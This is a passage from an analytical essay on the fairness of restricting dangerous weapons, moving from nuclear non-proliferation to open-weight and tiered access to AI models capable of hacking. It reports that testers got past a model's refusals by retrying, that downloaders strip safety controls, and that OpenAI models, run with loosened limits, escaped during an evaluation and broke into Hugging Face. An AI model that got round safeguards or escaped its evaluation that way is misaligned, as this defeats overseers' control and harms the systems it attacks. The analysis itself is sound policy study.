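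The treaty formally denies nuclear weapons to everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its members had no nuclear weapons anyway, so it has not yet changed who has access. Its supporters hope to make the weapons shameful, and that may happen slowly. In the meantime, it gives non-nuclear states a way to reject the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states without asking for nuclear weapons themselves.

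The NPT's members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 with no agreed outcome. The previous two, in 2015 and 2022, also failed, and Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three had never failed in a row before. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft to the members because he could see that they did not all agree.

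The immediate obstacle was Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The American delegate called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator" that was holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate answered that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

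For the question of power, what happened to the rest of the draft is more revealing. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about how to pursue disarmament but worked together to remove specific commitments to it. The United Nations' account lists what the drafters removed or weakened:

- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
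- criticism of states that modernise and expand their arsenals
- a policy of no first use
- a successor to New START, the expired treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals

The final draft kept references to Article VI and the statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. It would also have set aside time at the next conference, in 2031, for members to question the five about reports on their own progress. That modest form of accountability failed along with the rest of the document.

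The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. This makes the members formally equal, but it favours those who are happy with things as they are. When the conference fails, the five keep their weapons, while the others, as Nakamitsu reminded them, are still bound by their legal obligations.

### From "they dominate us" to "everyone should have it"

Suppose we accept that when only some people have a weapon, they dominate those who lack it. Giving everyone the weapon would end the domination, but so would denying it to everyone, which is better if the weapon has no positive value. The argument for giving everyone the weapon therefore needs a further premise, that denying it to everyone is not feasible.

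Even then, the number of towns with the device matters. If h towns out of n have it, there are h(n − h) pairs in which only one town has it and h(h − 1)/2 pairs in which both do. The table shows the results for ten towns. The last column assumes that each pair of armed towns has an independent 1% chance each year of using the device on each other.

| Towns with the device | Pairs where only one has it | Pairs where both have it | Yearly chance that armed towns attack each other |
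|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 10% |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 30% |
| 10 | 0 | 45 | 36% |

When a second town gets the device, the number of unequal pairs rises from 9 to 16. The first town no longer has power over the second, but the other eight now have two towns to fear instead of one. The number keeps rising until half the towns have the device. It returns to zero only when all of them do, which is also when the risk that they will attack one another is greatest.

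The same arithmetic applies to the 193 members of the United Nations. With five nuclear-armed states, there are 940 unequal pairs. Today there are nine such states, counting India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and 1,656 unequal pairs. A tenth would raise the number of pairs to 1,830.

Counting pairs is crude, since most of the paired countries have no quarrel with each other and some are allies. A defender of India's tests could say that its relationship with China mattered more than a hundred others. That may be right about India's interests, but someone who objects to domination in general has to care about Bangladesh's position as well as India's.

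The table also helps answer Singh's question about why a weapon that is safe in five countries should be dangerous in a sixth. Each new holder adds more potential conflicts than the one before, so it can be reasonable to stop the spread at any point, even an arbitrary one. But this is only a reason for having few holders, and by the same reasoning four would be better than five. It doesn't show that the first five should be the ones to keep their weapons.

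### Three remedies

People in the power of someone with a weapon can ask that nobody have it, that they have one too, or that rules bind whoever has it. Pettit describes two general strategies against domination, which match the last two requests. The first gives the weaker party enough power to defend itself or retaliate. The second sets up an authority that stops the stronger party from interfering at will. Pettit prefers the second, partly because people who protect themselves by threatening each other are still interfering with each other.

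| Remedy | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Denial for all | Inspections, and any protection the weapon gave | Someone hides a weapon or quickly builds a new one |
| Spread | More accidents, misuse and potential conflicts | New holders cannot keep their weapons safe, or a rival attacks before they are ready |
| Binding the holders | Slower decisions, and secrets shared with inspectors | The holders can ignore the rules or choose who enforces them |

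Denying everyone the weapon removes the power itself, so it is the only remedy that would satisfy Anderson, Pettit and Kolodny equally. If the weapon is worthless, the only real burden is checking that it is gone. Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because Waltz would say that abolishing them makes conventional wars between great powers more likely. People would also still know how to make them, so disarmed states might race to rebuild in a crisis, and the first to succeed would briefly be the only one with a bomb.

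Denial can also be partial, and a country that disarms alone relies on the goodwill of those that have not. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia kept its own weapons and later invaded. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it is unclear whether they could have protected it.

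A country can pursue spread without anyone else's consent, but the harm falls on everyone and spread is hard to reverse. As Sagan warned, the most dangerous period is often the beginning, when a rival can still hope to destroy the programme. The attacks on Iran illustrate this danger. Iran denies that it was about to acquire a bomb, but a rival may attack on suspicion alone. Spread makes most sense when denial is impossible, the new holder can look after its weapon, and no one is left without a weapon for it to dominate. The last condition holds for North and South because they are the only two towns, but it almost never holds in the real world.

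Binding the holders means letting them keep the weapon but limiting what they can do with it. North might keep its device behind a lock that also needs South's key. Neither town could then use it alone, and North's council would have to give reasons that South accepted, which is close to what Anderson means by equality. The drawback is that South could refuse even when North had a good reason to use the device, such as an attack by a third town. A weaker version would let inspectors from South count the devices and let a court hear complaints. Kolodny's account suggests that this would help even if North remained stronger, because North's officials would have to answer for what they did.

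The remedy fails if North can copy the key or appoint the judges. Nuclear weapons come close to this case. The International Court of Justice stated unanimously in 1996 that states have an obligation to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, but the opinion was only advisory, and Singh complains that the nuclear-weapon states decried it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested bombs, later brought cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, and the court dismissed them in 2016 without deciding whether any of the three had broken the obligation. The UN Security Council could in principle enforce disarmament, but the five nuclear-weapon states are its permanent members, and each has a veto. A rule does little to restrain those who can veto it, and the same would be true of rules that a company wrote for its own dangerous AI model.

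Still, binding can happen in small steps, each of which has some value without the next. A credible promise not to use nuclear weapons first would reduce what a holder could threaten. Regular questioning about arsenals would oblige officials to explain themselves to the people they could destroy. Non-nuclear states can press for both measures while they wait for abolition, and neither requires anyone else to build a bomb.

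## Judging open release of dangerous AI models

When a developer openly releases an AI model, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download and run it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can refuse requests and ban users. Some of the newest models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. If only a few companies control such a model, everyone else can complain that "they have it and we do not", and open release seems to resolve that complaint.

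The egalitarian argument for open release has three premises:

1. It is unjust for only some people to have access to a powerful model.
2. Open release gives everyone the same access.
3. An arrangement that gives everyone the same access is just.

The conclusion that open release is just follows from the premises, but the third premise would equally justify denying everyone access, for example by deleting the weights. Advocates of openness therefore need another reason to prefer universal access. They can argue that people are better off when everyone has the model than when nobody does, or that it is too late to deny it to everyone. Whether either argument works depends on the model.

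### What people lose without the weights

Capable AI models easily pass the first check because many people find them very valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run a model without sending their data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on it not to change or disappear. Open weights can also save them money. According to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

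The models can also make software safer. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai says its GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981. People who cannot use such a model miss out on something valuable, so the first premise is more plausible for AI than for a useless poison.

But a developer can't publish the helpful uses of a model and hold back the harmful ones. People who download a model can remove its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

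The second check is whether refusing someone access wrongs them. A company does not normally owe strangers its product, so on Broome's theory it is not unfair if only some of them get it. The company might owe them the weights if it had promised to publish the weights, or if taxpayers had funded the work. People whom the model puts in danger have a different claim, to protection, and publishing the weights is only one way to protect them. Open release does avoid one kind of wrong, because when nobody decides who may download the model, nobody can turn applicants away because of their nationality or because a clerk dislikes them.

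### Free weights and expensive hardware

The second premise is true of formal access, because no rule or price keeps anyone from downloading the weights. But effective access also takes hardware and skill. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open weights let anyone "with access to the needed computing power" use a model however they like. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some models are small enough to run on a personal device, but others need specialised hardware.

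GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is one of the large models. It has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and a computer running it must keep them all in memory. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1,506 gigabytes (GB). Users can compress them to 8 bits, which takes 753 GB, or to 4 bits, which takes about 377 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A top gaming graphics card has 32 GB of memory, so even the 4-bit version would need twelve.

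A server with eight data-centre processors, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB in total, enough for the 8-bit version and the text it is working on. Prices vary, but if each processor rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $1,150 for a weekend and $17,500 for a month.

It is usually cheaper to pay a company that already runs the model. AISI reports that, at the developers' advertised prices, a test run of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) cost about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $46 a run, the rented server would save an organisation money only if the organisation used more than 38 billion tokens a month and the server could process that many.

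So a small clinic can afford to use GLM-5.2, but it may not be able to get the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive. If it pays a host, the host handles its data and can end its access, although the clinic can then switch to another. If it rents a server for the weekend, it needs someone who can set it up and knows what to ask the model.

Hardware becomes less of an obstacle with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year or less. But by then, people with more money will be using better models.

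This matters for the third check, whether inequality is bad in itself, because we can infer little about how well people's lives go from their equal right to download a file. If large firms make much better use of the free weights than small ones, a release that benefits everybody could still widen the gap between them.

### What Hugging Face did with an open model

The strongest evidence that openness protects people without privileged access comes from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

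To find out what it had done, the company's responders had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, which meant submitting real attack commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The responders then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

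Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models. Ondrejka (2026) explains in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the models escaped while running with loosened safety limits. Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The episode fits the egalitarian argument well, because a company with a powerful closed model accidentally attacked another company, and commercial safeguards hindered the victim.

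Hugging Face itself drew a narrower conclusion. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company distributes open models and so has an interest in openness, but its advice to defenders is sensible whatever one thinks about open release.

It also isn't a typical victim, because it had the machines and experts to run a very large model. When a reader of the disclosure asked what smaller teams were supposed to do, another answered that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough. A blog comment is weak evidence, but four Sparks have 512 GB of memory in total, which is enough to run the 4-bit version, though slowly.

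The responders needed one capable model that would answer their questions, which didn't require everybody to have GLM-5.2. A closed developer could have provided such a model after checking who they were, but the open model was the one they could use at the time without waiting for anyone's approval.

### Who gets hurt when attackers have the same model

The fourth check is how badly off the victims are. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated. He points out that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics in a week.

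Much of this disagreement concerns how the benefits to defenders spread. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 5% chance of a serious attack every year, and only 20 have security staff who can use an open model. If only those 20 benefit, release might halve their risk and double the risk for the other 80. But if the developers of software that all the hospitals share use the model to fix flaws in that software, every hospital could become safer. The figures below are invented to illustrate the difference.

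| Situation | Risk for the 20 hospitals with security staff | Risk for the 80 without | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 5% | 5% | 5 |
| After release, if only hospitals with staff benefit | 2.5% | 10% | 8.5 |
| After release, if shared software improves | 3% | 3% | 3 |

In the second row, equal access to the weights makes the hospitals with the least protection worse off, and the priority view counts their losses more heavily if their patients are also poorer. The fifth check, whether everyone has enough, gives a similar result. If a hospital counts as secure enough when its yearly risk is below 6%, all 100 are secure enough before release and only 20 afterwards. In the third row, both checks favour release.

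Real releases probably combine the two. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Small organisations are short of experts, and AI could partly make up for this, so she thinks limiting access can widen the gap between organisations that can defend themselves and those that can't. She adds that writing an exploit takes the same skill as judging how urgently a flaw needs fixing. She also says the export controls on cryptography in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders.

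Baloo's own evidence also shows a problem with relying on shared software, since finding more flaws doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. AI-generated vulnerability reports have overwhelmed the volunteers who maintain open-source projects, and the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced a month off from reviewing them.

Fixing a flaw can even help attackers for a while. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could study them to find the flaws in the version everyone was still running. A large company might be able to protect itself in the meantime, but someone with an old laptop has to wait for the update.

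Baloo expects defenders to gain more in the end but thinks the current momentum favours attackers. If she is right, people who can't defend themselves suffer much of the harm from release early on, and the benefits come later. Release might still be worthwhile, but advocates of openness can't justify it by saying that everyone received the same weights.

### Power over users and power over victims

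The sixth check, on whether access gives some people power over others, supports openness most strongly. The developer of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, and customers usually can't prevent this. On Pettit's account, a business that depends on the model is then at the developer's mercy, even if the developer behaves well. With open weights, the business can keep the version it has. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that governments could more easily interfere with people's access to information if only a few closed models existed. In *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) argues that openness can increase people's agency over AI.

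These are good reasons to want several strong open models, but weaker reasons to publish every model, because release also gives power to people no one can hold accountable. A hospital can complain to a regulator about a company that sells it a closed model, but it has no such recourse against an anonymous ransomware crew. Anderson's objection to living at the mercy of others applies to the hospital's patients as much as to the developer's customers.

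Keeping models closed does not remove the danger either, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Anyone who wants to restrict access for safety should also want outsiders to be able to inspect the companies that still have it.

Even after a model is openly released, those who control access to chips keep some power over its use, because people still need chips to run and train models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Controls on chips might limit dangerous uses, but they would also let the governments that impose them decide who can make full use of supposedly open models.

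### Release cannot be undone

A company that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but it cannot take back a released model, because other people have copies that nobody can find or monitor. AISI therefore describes the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model as "persistent and irreversible". Release rules out both universal denial and one-sided access, in the terms used for North and South, whatever anyone later learns about the model.

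This gives developers a reason to wait even when they expect release to do more good than harm. Suppose there is a 70% chance that release helps defenders more than attackers, which would raise well-being by 3 units, and a 30% chance that it helps attackers more, which would lower it by 5. Releasing the model now has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6. But if testing would reveal which result to expect, the developer could wait and release the model only if it would help defenders more. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, minus whatever defenders lose in the meantime, so it is better as long as they lose less than 1.5.

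If defenders lose 0.25 units for each month they go without the model, the developer should be willing to wait up to six months for a clear test result. It should not wait if the tests are unlikely to change its decision, or if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model.

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If a hospital is attacked because it lacked a good defensive tool, publishing one later doesn't restore its patients' health. And if a few companies become indispensable while everyone else waits, their power may be hard to reduce later. Still, a developer that has waited too long can then release the model.

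In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners in the meantime. The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The 11-day delay gave Z.ai some time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but was probably too short for maintainers to fix thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities and get the fixes to users.

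### Marginal risk

Advocates of openness often reply that criminals already have similar tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this reply carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They also proposed considering how well existing defences would cope. They reviewed studies of possible misuse and found too little evidence to tell how much risk open models were adding.

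The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The expected harm without it includes harm from every other model attackers can get. If GLM-5.2 is already public, someone who objects to releasing a new model has to show what it lets attackers do that GLM-5.2 doesn't.

Researchers can now partly measure this for hacking. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. The natural comparison was GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits for the software that runs web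 pages in Google's Chrome browser, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

Kimi K3 was noticeably more capable than the models that were already open. It was still far behind the best American closed models, which reached step 28.5 on average. Those models also ran code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

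However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker open model than from the stronger closed one, and marginal risk depends on what criminals can use.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to estimate that rate reliably, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in. Many clinics and local councils probably have such systems.

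Assessments of marginal risk can also miss the total risk from a series of releases. Each new model may add little, but once it is public it becomes part of what attackers already have, and the next model is compared with that. Ten releases that each add 2 percentage points to a hospital's yearly risk of attack together add 20. A developer can avoid this mistake by also comparing its model with what was available a few years ago.

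By the same reasoning, if attackers gain almost nothing from a new model because similar ones are already public, defenders usually gain little from it too. So advocates of release can't easily claim both that it is harmless because everyone already has such a model and that it is urgent because defenders don't. Release could still be both harmless and urgent if the new model were much cheaper to run, or better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

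DeepSeek announced a policy along these lines in December 2026, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The company will still publish weights but will sort its models into three levels. It can publish models that pose less risk than the strongest open model. Models that match or exceed that one, but fall short of the world's best, must meet extra conditions. DeepSeek will not publish the weights of frontier models unless it has documented a margin of safety.

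This is a reasonable compromise for a company committed to openness, particularly because the strictest rule applies where there is no similar open model. But the first two levels depend on what other companies have published, so DeepSeek's standard becomes looser if a rival releases something reckless.

### How long closed models stay ahead

Keeping a model closed would be pointless if someone else published an equally good one the following week. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it checked how far back one had to go to find a leading model that was not significantly better than the strongest open model available that day. It compared the models on an index that combines results from many tests, and the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

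The four-month estimate depends on a generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

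AISI's July 2026 comparison looked only at hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4-Pro. AISI also ran each model through the simulated corporate network ten times. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that its results don't predict when open models will match two closed ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances that April.

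The table compares these two estimates with three others:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 on the stricter definition) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General comparison | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American companies are making it harder to train new models on their models' answers. The estimates use different tests, so the table is not good evidence of a trend, but they all put the lag at well under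 a year.

During those months, the developer has the model's full abilities, its customers have whatever the safeguards allow, and everyone else has an older open model. Closing the best models therefore still leaves some people with access to them. At most, it delays attackers from using similar abilities without safeguards, and AISI describes this delay as a window in which defenders can prepare.

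That supports restricting the most dangerous models only if someone uses the delay well. Developers could use their best models to fix the software that hospitals and small businesses depend on, and no one would publish a similar model until the fixes had reached users. The delay would then help the people with the least protection, even though they had no access to the models. If developers only sell early access, a hospital that couldn't afford it will still have the same flaws in its software when the open model comes out six months later.

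## Judging tiered access to dangerous AI models

A developer that keeps its best model closed still has to decide who may use the model's riskier abilities. Under tiered access, it gives users different capabilities depending on how it has vetted them. People can then complain that "they have it and we do not" even though the model's weights are unpublished. The most developed schemes concern hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same abilities.

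### How the programmes work

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic officials considered the model too dangerous to sell. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, used it to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

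Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, but security professionals with a paid account can apply to a second scheme, which loosens the models' safeguards so that they refuse less security work. Its rules appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026 the scheme has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Attacking critical systems, such as power grids, with permission |
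| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Proof of skill and of a real testing business or team | Authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

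An organisation that requests a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic normally keeps records of how participants use the models so it can look for misuse.

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it announced plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who is using them. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, while Daybreak Red also covers break-in tests and exploits, and includes models trained specially for security.

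Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan and a physical security key. On OpenAI's current list, Blue does not loosen the safeguards on several of the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher who passes every check gets more freedom with some older models but not with these newer ones, unless OpenAI makes an exception.

### What the tiers share out

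"Access to a dangerous model" covers several things, which the two companies grant separately. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company offers Fable to the public with safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas, and keeps Mythos for vetted organisations. So a member of the public who complains about having no access to Mythos is complaining only about the restricted uses, since Fable provides the rest.

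Every tier of Anthropic's verification programme prohibits some uses, including extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Because the rules allow no customer these uses, nobody can complain that another customer has been given more. The ban does not stop everyone, since an extortionist can lie about what an exploit is for, and the company's own staff may have access that customers lack. Even so, an applicant has no more claim to these uses than to a poison with no good use.

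The tiers share out what remains, which is mostly dual-use work. An exploit, for instance, can show a software company that a reported flaw is real and urgent, or it can let a thief in. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. This is Anthropic's own count, and the company thinks the hard part is now checking, reporting and repairing what the model finds. But if even one of those repairs prevented an attack, the capability has positive value.

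Refusing an honest defender therefore has a downside, and the developer can't justify the refusal by saying that what it withheld was worthless. It has to show that it selects people for good reasons. Developers and governments have selected people by need, trustworthiness, means and nationality.

### The size of the disaster

Project Glasswing selects partners largely by need, measured by how many people an attack on them would harm. Anthropic estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a company can supervise only 200 organisations, selecting them by this criterion is a sensible way to prevent as much harm as possible.

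Counting the people affected also leaves out small organisations almost by definition. If 5,000 rural hospitals each serve 20,000 people, together they serve 100 million, but none comes close to that number alone. On the priority view, their patients could deserve more attention than a large bank's customers if they are poorer and have no other hospital nearby, but the count does not include either factor.

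But it doesn't follow that each hospital should have Mythos. If all 5,000 use the same program for patient records, giving the model to the company that maintains the program could protect more patients than giving it to any one hospital. Many of the partners Anthropic added in June are such vendors. So the priority view supports choosing the vendors whose customers are least able to protect themselves, even if other vendors have more customers.

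Anthropic does not claim that its selection is complete. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme has about 200 partners, which is only 0.2 per cent of even 100,000, so most of those who need the tools were always going to be outside it at first.

### Telling defenders from attackers

Trustworthiness is the most relevant criterion, since the model is restricted because some people would misuse it. Trustworthiness is hard to observe, and a passport is little evidence of how someone will behave, so the programmes rely on indirect evidence such as professional certificates, a registered business, or public credit for reporting a flaw. The programmes also make misuse easier to trace and punish, which may deter would-be misusers whom the vetting missed.

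When attackers are a small enough share of applicants, even good vetting will refuse more honest people than attackers. For illustration, suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants are attackers. If the vetting catches nine of them but also wrongly refuses 5% of the 990 honest applicants, it turns away about 50 honest people.

A careful second review might admit 40 of those 50 defenders, but also one more criminal. It would be worthwhile if the 40 defenders did more good than the one criminal did harm. That is easy to believe for incident response, which is mostly reading logs, but not for attacks on power grids, so stricter rules for Specialized Access make sense. This difference in risk can justify different rules without demeaning anyone in the lower tier.

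### What it costs to qualify

The model's fees are modest compared with the damage from a serious attack. Anthropic's starting price for Mythos 5.2 is $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes, so a job that reads 100 million tokens and writes 5 million costs $1,000 at those rates. A small hospital could pay this for an occasional scan.

The security requirements are harder to meet. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its own devices, limits outgoing network traffic and runs background checks on staff. An in-house team must also document its organisation's security programme with a recognised security certificate, the relevant section of an annual report, or a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. Large companies tend to have these already, while a small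 hospital might need to hire somebody to arrange them.

These requirements protect everyone, because a thief who takes over a weakly protected account gets the model too, so they are not a disguised preference for the rich. However, they make it hardest for the organisations with the least security to get help with security. The developer could keep the standard and help poorer applicants meet it, for example by lending them managed laptops. That would address the complaint better than lowering the standard, which would expose the same hospitals to theft.

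Money at least does not buy access to Daybreak directly, since OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees it. If OpenAI auctioned places, a ransomware group that had made a lot of money that year could outbid most hospitals.

### The June directive

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around the models' safeguards.

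The company then disabled both models for all its customers. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, attributes this to the difficulty of complying any other way. On 27 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which the government told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models.

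For 15 days, neither American nor foreign customers had the models. This was levelling down in the full sense, because American customers lost something useful and no foreigner gained. It still served a purpose if the flaw in the safeguards was serious, but equality was not part of the justification. For the next three days, some American organisations had Mythos and foreign ones did not.

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Apart from any special duties to their own citizens, governments do have a practical reason to treat foreigners differently, because people who misuse a model from abroad are harder to prosecute. But Fable 5 was on general sale, so the directive as written would have let an American fraudster keep using it while cutting off a French hospital's security team. It also applied to foreign engineers whom Anthropic had trusted enough to employ. If the government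 was worried about a gap in the safeguards, Americans could exploit that gap too.

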